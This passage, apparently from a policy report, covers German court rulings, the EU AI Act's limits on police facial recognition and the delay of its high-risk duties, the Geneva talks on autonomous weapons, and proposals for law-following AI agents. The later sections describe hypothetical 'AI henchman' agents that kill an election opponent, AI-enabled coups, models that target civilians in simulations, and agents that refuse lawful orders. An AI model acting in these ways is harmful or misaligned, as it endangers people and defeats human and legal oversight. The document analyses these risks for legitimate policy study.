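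The court has bound legislators more firmly than any US court has bound a president on the conduct of a war. Hamburg lost its power immediately, and Hesse changed its law by the deadline. But the court works slowly. Hesse's police used an unconstitutional power for more than four years, and the second complaint has been pending for about two. A state that rewrites its law every few years can keep using powers the court has not yet reviewed, without ever defying a ruling.

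### Hijacked airliners and human dignity

The court set a more absolute limit in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. The law had taken effect in January 2005. Several lawyers and a pilot challenged it, arguing that they flew often enough to be at risk.

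The court held that killing the passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects, which violates human dignity however many people it would save. Dignity is the first guarantee in the German constitution, and parliament cannot remove it by amendment. The limit is close to a rule because it depends on whether there are innocent people on board. The court said that dignity would not protect hijackers who were alone in the plane, and it did not decide how the principle applies in war.

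In 2007 German Defense Minister Franz Josef Jung said that in an emergency he would order a hijacked plane shot down despite the ruling, and an association of fighter pilots advised its members not to obey. No such case has arisen, so nobody knows whether officials and pilots would follow the ruling if a plane were minutes from a stadium. Under the court's reasoning, Germany could hardly authorize software to decide whether to shoot down a plane by counting lives.

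### How the AI Act limits police facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. It also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a developer could argue that a score built partly on arrest records falls outside the ban.

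The ban on live facial recognition is the most detailed. Police may not use it to identify people in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

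Before the police can rely on an exception, their country must pass a law allowing the use, and a judge or an independent authority must then approve it. In an emergency, the police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, much as US agents could under the 1978 wiretapping law. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete all the data and results.

A large railway station makes the line easier to see:

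| What the police want to do | Does Article 5 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Search live video for a kidnapped child | Yes, with a national law and approval |
| Search live video for a murder suspect | Yes, with a national law and approval |
| Search live video for a pickpocket | No, because ordinary theft is not on the list |
| Identify everyone at a protest as it happens | No |
| Search yesterday's recordings for the pickpocket | The ban doesn't apply |

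Searching recordings, the last row in the table, is the main way around the ban. The act treats these searches as high-risk and requires approval for most of them, but legislators postponed that requirement along with others. The act counts a search after a short delay as "live", so the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

Germany's federal police gained the power to use live recognition on 28 October 2026, under a provision that the governing parties added to a law at the last minute, according to CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026). regensburg-digital's *Einstieg in den Überwachungsstaat oder notwendiges Mittel?* reports that the software may react only to people whom the police have placed in a special file with a judge's order. Carolin Wagner, a Social Democrat who voted for the law, told the site that the power covers only terrorist threats,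 kidnapping, trafficking and missing people in mortal danger. That is narrower than the AI Act, which would also allow a search for an armed robber.

Hesse has used live facial recognition near Frankfurt's main station since July 2025. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, notes that about 500,000 people pass through the station every day. The only match Jennissen knows of is a teenager who had not returned to a psychiatric hospital. If cameras scanned that many faces a day and the software wrongly matched one in 50,000, there would be ten false alarms a day. Jennissen also points out that Hesse's law omits basic supervision and reporting duties that the AI Act requires. Doña Carmen, an association that supports sex workers, has sued in an administrative court and hopes to bring the case before the constitutional court.

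The new federal law also lets the federal police use software to detect suspicious movements, such as someone drawing a knife, according to ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen*. Article 5 doesn't prohibit this, because the software does not identify anyone. The software may not work well. Jennissen reports that trials in Mannheim and Hamburg produced more than 1,400 alerts, of which the police considered 11 relevant.

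### Human oversight, duties and fines

Systems that the act classes as high-risk are legal but come with duties. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually belong in this class. Any live facial recognition that Article 5 allows also belongs in it.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the act explicitly names. This is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but still mostly a standard. Like the Pentagon's directive, it covers how a system is designed but doesn't specify how carefully anyone must review a result.

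Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a facial recognition match until at least two competent people have separately checked it. An inspector could confirm from a log that they had done so. However, a country may exempt its police, border and asylum authorities by law if it considers the requirement disproportionate, and these are the agencies most likely to detain someone over a false match.

The act divides the work between the company that develops a system, which it calls the provider, and the organization that uses it, the deployer:

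| | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses risks, checks the training data, tests accuracy and designs the means of oversight | If a public body, assesses the effects on people's rights |
| During use | Monitors performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversee it and keeps logs for at least six months |

A police force that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes an ordinary program for a high-risk use, also takes on the developer's duties. This stops the developer and the police from each blaming the other for the change.

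Breaking an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum is €280 million. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent. The defense bills in the US Congress contain no comparable penalties.

But each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The act's best-known ban, on live facial recognition, applies to using the technology for law enforcement, so a police force would usually be the one breaking it. If a country exempts its police from fines, they would not face the act's heaviest penalty for violating the ban. Regulators and courts could still intervene, as the plaintiffs in Frankfurt want.

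### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if the user is a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments did not want the EU to regulate their armies. The act therefore allows fines for a company that scores job applicants unlawfully, but it does not cover military software that picks targets, which is the subject of separate talks on a weapons treaty.

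The word "exclusively" matters when a product has two customers. Suppose a company sells a program that finds people in drone video. The army uses it to locate enemy soldiers, and the police use it to look for suspects. The army's use stays outside the act, but the company must meet the act's requirements for police use. If the army lends its copy to the police for a weekend, that use falls under the act, according to the act's introduction, and the police must make sure the program complies.

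Law enforcement and national security are harder to separate in shared work on terrorism. A police officer who searches for a bomber is enforcing the law, but an intelligence officer may run the same search on the same computer and call it national security. On paper, the act should cover a shared system, because it no longer serves only excluded purposes. But the government would be the first to describe the system's purpose, and it could buy the intelligence service a separate copy, which might fall outside the act.

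The EU's highest court may limit such arguments. In a 2020 case about phone and internet records, it ruled that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security. But that case concerned an older privacy law, and the AI Act's exclusion is worded more broadly.

National law then has to set the limits. In November 2026, the Bundestag passed a reform that gives Germany's intelligence services new AI powers. In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue that legislators treated the sense of urgency since Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a "magic formula" that excused them from the usual safeguards. They would also have expected tighter control of the domestic service than the reform provides.

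Germany's constitution has no exclusion like Article 2(3). In 2020 the constitutional court held that the foreign intelligence service must respect basic rights even when it spies on foreigners abroad. The court was more cautious about military force in July 2025, when it rejected a complaint by two Yemenis who wanted Germany to act against the use of the US air base at Ramstein for drone strikes. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only in narrow circumstances that it did not find in that case.

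### The postponement of the high-risk duties

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November 2025.

The official reason was that companies needed technical standards before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* likewise attributes businesses' concern about the August date to the lack of standards and guidance. The US government was also pressing Europe to relax its technology laws, but it is hard to tell how much that contributed.

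The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports.

| Part of the act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for police | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
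| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amended act keeps a grace period for them. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

Supporters of the delay can argue that it made the duties workable. For example, the act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a technical standard, developers and inspectors cannot tell what that means for a face-matching program. Europe's standards bodies had missed their original deadline in 2025. Enforcing the duties on time could have meant punishing companies for guessing wrong, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. Legislators also made the change openly, by a vote, and strengthened other parts of the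 act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office among the amendments.

Critics can reply that a limit isn't binding if the companies it restrains can get it postponed just before it starts. Legislators knew in 2024 that the duties would need standards, and they set the date anyway. Industry experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write those standards, so companies have some influence over whether the standards are ready on time. Businesses that prepared for the original date gained nothing from doing so. The people the duties were meant to protect must wait another 16 months and have received no compensation for the delay.

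The critics' argument is stronger for police systems than for commercial ones. A police force doesn't need a European standard to train its officers, keep logs or have two people check a match. Legislators could have postponed the developers' duties and let most of the users' duties begin in August 2026, but they postponed both. Companies had requested the delay for commercial reasons, but it also postponed duties that the police could have met.

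The Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on when the standards were finished, with the new dates only as a final deadline. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators vote to change the date again.

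## Negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty

The EU's AI Act excludes military software, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend two more years on a text but didn't commit to making it binding.

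### Consensus and the 2026 deadline

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal that the other 127 support. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to block treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up its own talks on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for treaty negotiations, and the United States and Israel joined those three in opposing it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

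General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and governments sometimes vote against principles they accept elsewhere. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a 118 to 9 vote in 2025 to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had promised human control over nuclear launch.

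In Geneva in 2023, the CCW's parties told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks, and the group adopted the final version by consensus in September 2026. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiations, including more than half of the CCW's parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

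Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. The talks ran through the last night and ended on the morning of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia drew out the talks to resist stricter limits, and the United States also opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian reporting. Ukraine, though at war, was among the states that supported a treaty or were willing to accept one.

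The experts now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the experts will again need consensus, and Türkiye had said in September that their work should not be a step toward a binding treaty.

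Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate by majority vote, as the UN General Assembly did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty has clear prohibitions, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the first tier would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

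Under the second tier, armies could use other autonomous weapons within limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. They would also need a way to deactivate the weapon or have it disable itself, and the weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. The draft sets no numerical limits, so a commander could decide that two hours or two weeks was an adequate time limit.

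The first tier adds little, because the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Türkiye told the group that, by the chair's explanation, the text only restated existing obligations. This probably helps explain how states that oppose a treaty could accept the text.

The group weakened the draft further in its last week. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without those terms, it is harder to judge whether a user could have anticipated a weapon's effects.

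The chair also dropped a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal.

### Red Cross and American wording

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted firmer limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines uses the same quoted words.

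The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries troops becomes a lawful target because of its use, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it.

Both proposals are close to rules, because an engineer could often tell from the target profile whether a weapon complied. They would also require armies to give up some uses of autonomous weapons. For example, insurgents often fight from pickup trucks, which are military targets only because of that use, so a person would have to select each truck.

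US diplomats prefer the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the group, the United States argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In 2026 it sought flexibility on human judgment even in the nonbinding text, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

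Suppose a commander believes that only enemy soldiers are in a small wood, and sends a drone with a thermal camera to attack anyone who moves there. The ICRC's wording forbids this because the drone is set to target people. The American wording would probably allow it if the commander had good information and the drone had passed its tests.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The drone singles out a person, and a soldier who saw that person's raised hands would have to hold fire. An artillery shell can't recognize surrender either, but gunners usually fire at a place rather than at a particular person.

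The September text requires "control and human judgment", which appears to combine the two approaches. Britain had supported this word order, while Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that the phrase created no new standard and didn't require constant control. States therefore still disagree about what a commander must do, despite agreeing on the wording.

### How a definition can empty a ban

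Israel's Harpy is a drone that carries a built-in warhead and can circle for hours. When it detects a radar signal that matches its stored list, it dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack. Its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Türkiye. The ICRC's proposals would allow the Harpy, because a military radar is neither a person nor a civilian object, but would limit the time and area in which it could operate. Those limits would apply only if the treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon covered the Harpy.

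Russia, China and the United States each proposed changes to the definition on 31 August, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Definition of a lethal autonomous weapon | Does it cover the Harpy? |
|---|---|
| Can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention (2025 draft) | Yes |
| Engages the target "with lethal force" (United States) | Disputed, because the target is equipment but its crew may be inside |
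| Engages the target, "causing death to a person" (Russia) | Not when it destroys only a radar |
| Designed to kill people and capable of it (China) | Probably not, because its makers designed it to destroy radars |

Earlier proposals were narrower still. In 2019 Russia defined these weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance", which might exclude the Harpy because the whole drone is a munition. In 2022 China proposed banning only systems that combined five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would affect almost nothing in service, and a manufacturer could avoid it by fitting an off switch.

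The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has this kind of problem. It defines them as weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. Governments have argued that white phosphorus shells fall outside the definition because their main purpose is to make smoke, although the phosphorus burns people just as badly.

In den Bosch avoided this by basing the definition on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. He put that interpretation on record in a formal session on 4 September, according to a second United Nations transcript. Under it, a drone with a locked autonomous mode would arguably count as autonomous, although the Pentagon's directive probably exempts it from senior review.

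Another weakness of the definition is that it excludes any weapon whose operators have determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". An officer might, for example, tell a Harpy to attack "the enemy radars in this valley". Pakistan's delegate warned that if a description like this counted as a specific group, the definition would exclude the weapons that had prompted the talks. The ICRC wanted to change the phrase to "group of specific targets". The chair kept the original wording but recorded that a particular formation is a specific group and a category of targets is not. His explanation is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition.

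Brazil raised a harder case, in which the officer chooses one particular radar and the drone searches for it for hours. A radar on a truck driving at 30 kilometers an hour could be up to 10 kilometers away after 20 minutes and 180 kilometers away after six hours. The area it could be in would then be 324 times as large, and the officer would know much less about any civilians nearby. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if the operator also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Ireland supported the change because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable over time.

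### Is existing law enough?

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia told a September meeting it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia held that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. This argument deserves some weight, because a ban written too early might rule out a weapon that hits fewer civilians than the shells it replaces.

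A commander's general duties to protect civilians already apply to autonomous weapons. However, the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The commander must then judge the likely harm in advance for every place the weapon might reach.

Existing law also requires many states to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, parties must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer reviewing the Harpy would first ask whether any treaty banned it, and then whether it was indiscriminate by nature. The Harpy would probably pass, since troops can aim it at areas with only military radars. The lawyer would then consider its likely uses, and might forbid launching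 it near an airport whose civilian radar sent signals similar to a military radar's.

A good review can therefore produce precise limits, but each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of the protocol's more than 170 parties are known to conduct these reviews regularly. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. Türkiye objected when the chair borrowed language from Article 36. Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct new reviews after changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, but they wouldn't be required to.

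An Article 36 review can only apply limits that already exist in law. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that existing law allowed using lasers against soldiers, even if the lasers blinded them. In 1995 the CCW's parties changed the law by banning lasers designed to blind.

### The landmine and blinding-laser bans

The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 is the most encouraging precedent. States adopted it by consensus before any army had used such weapons widely. The Pentagon canceled a laser program that year. China, which had marketed a blinding laser, later joined the protocol, as did Russia and the United States. No army is known to have regularly used blinding lasers since.

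But armies gave up little under the protocol. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so soldiers may still use lasers to guide bombs, disable sensors or temporarily dazzle people. A weapon that blinds soldiers also has few advantages over one that stops them by other means. Autonomous drones are much more valuable, because they can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio links.

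Antipersonnel mines are a closer comparison, since they were cheap and widely used when states banned them. In 1996, a group of governments led by Canada gave up on the CCW and negotiated a ban outside it within about a year. More than 160 states eventually joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. The treaty's parties destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine pushed them above 6,000 in 2024.

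In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily in Ukraine. The treaty requires six months' notice, and the last of the five withdrawals took effect in February 2026. If a state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave while it was at war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

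The clause perversely kept the country that Russia had invaded in the treaty, while letting neighbors that only feared an invasion leave. It also gives any threatened government a reason to withdraw early. On the other hand, no state left in the treaty's first quarter-century, and the five that later withdrew all followed the procedure openly instead of cheating.

A new CCW protocol would normally also let states withdraw with one year's notice. That notice would protect other countries less from autonomous weapons than from mines. Finland had destroyed its mines and would need to make or buy new ones, but a government with drones whose autonomous functions were locked could prepare the software during the notice period and unlock the whole fleet the day after it ended. A three-year period would give neighbors more warning, although countries on a dangerous border might then refuse to join.

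The treaty could instead release a state from its obligations if an enemy used banned weapons first. Many governments attached this condition when they joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons in war. Such a condition might have reassured Finland and Poland, but applying it requires a way to establish who broke the ban first.

### Verifying what the software does

Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but autonomous drones are harder to count because they may differ from supervised ones only in their software. As with nuclear launch systems, an update could make any inspection's findings out of date, and states are reluctant to show their code. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data.

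Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed in 2013 that states verify individual attacks instead of inspecting every weapon. Each time an operator approved an attack, the control system would save the evidence the operator saw and the order to fire. It would compute a short code, known as a cryptographic hash, from this record and send only the code to an international body. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If another state alleged that a strike was autonomous, the accused government would have to hand over the record, and inspectors could check it against the code.

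This would keep most military secrets safe, because inspectors would see only the disputed record. It would also make a human decision hard to fabricate after the attack. But software could generate a false approval at the moment of the attack, and a government could deny that the drone was its own. Even an authentic record proves only that somebody approved the attack, perhaps after considering it for just two seconds.

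Some of the ICRC's limits would be easier for outsiders to check. A drone's fuel or battery capacity limits how long it can search, and its sensors offer clues about what it can recognize. Investigators can also study wreckage, as both sides in Ukraine do with captured drones. If they recovered intact software that identified and attacked people without an operator, they would have good evidence that a ban on targeting people had been broken. They could not tell from that software whether a commander had exercised "appropriate" judgment before launching the drone.

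## AI systems designed to obey the law

Treaties, statutes and contracts restrain the people who use AI, so they fail if those people ignore them and nobody enforces them. Another approach is to design the AI system itself to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. They argue that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

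### Duties without rights

Laws impose duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't a person. If an agent deletes evidence of a crime, its user or developer may be liable, but the agent has broken no law. O'Keefe and colleagues would treat agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties for babies, who can own property but have almost no legal duties. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, note that imposing duties on a cow would make no sense, but an AI agent can read a statute and work out whether a planned action would violate it.

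Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read ordinary legal language, look up amendments and consult a human lawyer about hard cases. They also wouldn't have to obey every law, and O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about the Constitution and the central parts of criminal law than about laws against jaywalking.

Many crimes require intent, which is hard to establish in software. Most participants at a 2025 workshop favored attributing to an AI system whatever intention best explained its behavior (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Some objected that making the agent responsible could distract from its developer's responsibility. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal.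 These objections matter less if the main duty falls on the people who build and deploy agents, and who can be fined or imprisoned.

A more serious limitation is that a law-following agent would inherit every gap in the law. It would probably agree to search the purchased location records of two million Americans, because no statute or ruling clearly forbids it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Strict obedience can also be the wrong response to a bad rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules.

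### Subordinates who might refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal but not law-abiding an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Human subordinates make similar calculations, but they also fear prison and may have a conscience. An AI henchman wouldn't testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory.

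In one hypothetical example, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, an order that human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

O'Keefe and colleagues would start by regulating AI agents in government, and a prison example shows why. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will usually pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights law covers only a "person", the medical staff were themselves deceived, and the state is immune. Private companies have less immunity, so lawsuits and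 prosecutions deter them more. O'Keefe and colleagues are therefore unsure how far to regulate private agents in advance.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, but would need only obedient AI systems if those systems could do the same jobs. People may refuse to cooperate, and such refusals have sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

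Replacing people with AI also removes the protection that comes from numbers. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997 percent

One refusal may be enough to expose an illegal plan. If 100 copies of the same AI model receive an illegal order, and each has about a 10 percent chance of refusing, they will probably all respond the same way, so the chance of any refusal stays close to 10 percent. If 100 people with the same chance of refusing decided independently, at least one would almost certainly refuse, but people often copy each other and fear punishment. In 1968, US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and only a few soldiers refused to take part.

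US military law gives soldiers limited room to refuse orders. The Manual for Courts-Martial presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one does so at personal risk. The presumption doesn't cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can't use it as a defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders at My Lai, but a court-martial convicted him of murder in 1971.

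Even discussing the duty to refuse illegal orders can be risky. In November 2025 six members of Congress, including Slotkin and Kelly, reminded troops in a video that they could refuse such orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior", and the Pentagon opened an investigation of Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

An AI agent could apply the same test of obvious illegality, and would then refuse to shoot prisoners. The test would help much less with waterboarding or warrantless wiretapping, because government lawyers had approved both in writing.

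### An order backed by a secret legal opinion

Suppose a president orders an AI agent at the NSA to intercept the calls of 5,000 people in the United States without court orders. A statute forbids this, but a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concludes that the statute cannot restrict the president in wartime. A court would probably reject that conclusion.

| What the agent follows | What it does | Main cost |
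|---|---|---|
| The secret opinion | Intercepts the calls | A few lawyers can approve what Congress banned |
| Its own reading of the law | Probably refuses | Every copy repeats any mistake |
| The ruling a court would probably give | Refuses | Judges have never answered many of the questions |
| None of these, leaving the task to people | Stands aside | This becomes a veto if no people can do the job |
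| An actual court order | Waits for a judge | Delay, and great power for one judge |

The argument for following the opinion is that the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch and usually delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An agency would also struggle to function if its software overruled its lawyers. But an AI agent that followed OLC in 2001 would have started the wiretapping immediately and would not have threatened to resign in 2004, as senior officials did.

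An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law would be independent of the president's lawyers, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. A popular model could apply that conclusion across the government overnight, far beyond the one office that an official with the same theory would affect.

They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because judges would then keep the final say. The agent would have to assume that a judge would decide whether the wiretaps were legal, even though, since *Clapper*, courts are likely to dismiss a lawsuit over secret surveillance for lack of standing. Such a dismissal doesn't make the surveillance lawful. The agent also couldn't count on hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. Prediction works poorly for most targeting decisions abroad, because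 there are few rulings to base it on.

O'Keefe and colleagues also quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecasting scenario, that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Staying out is neutral only while the military has enough soldiers to act without AI.

For the wiretaps, the agent could wait for the surveillance court, which can approve emergency wiretaps after they begin. But one judge's unusual ruling could change the behavior of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues would send such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

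Waiting is much more dangerous during an attack. Suppose the agent is ordered to destroy a missile launcher that will fire at a US base in ten minutes, and it refuses because it wrongly concludes that the strike is illegal. Soldiers could die as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that a weapon that refuses to strike a lawful target could endanger the troops who depend on it.

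Wrongful refusals could also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and an agent refuses 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones, so commanders would soon come to see a refusal as a malfunction.

A reasonable compromise would let a named commander override an AI agent's refusal in an emergency, with an automatic report to a court or an inspector general within a day. The agent would still refuse obvious crimes, such as killing prisoners, whatever the commander or the Office of Legal Counsel said. The rule would need to define emergencies narrowly, or overrides could become as routine as waivers for "urgent military need".

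Congress also might not have the power to impose any of this. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that a law-following requirement would not intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law, but they want a stronger case because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to executive power. A requirement that AI systems refuse to commit crimes would be easier to defend than one that let them block lawful orders, which could look like giving command of the armed forces to someone other than the president.

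### How well models refuse unlawful instructions

Lack of legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to building AI systems that obey the law. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. Whether a model acts on that knowledge is a separate question, and the results depend heavily on how researchers test for this.

Some models performed badly when they had to choose targets themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 multi-turn crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent.

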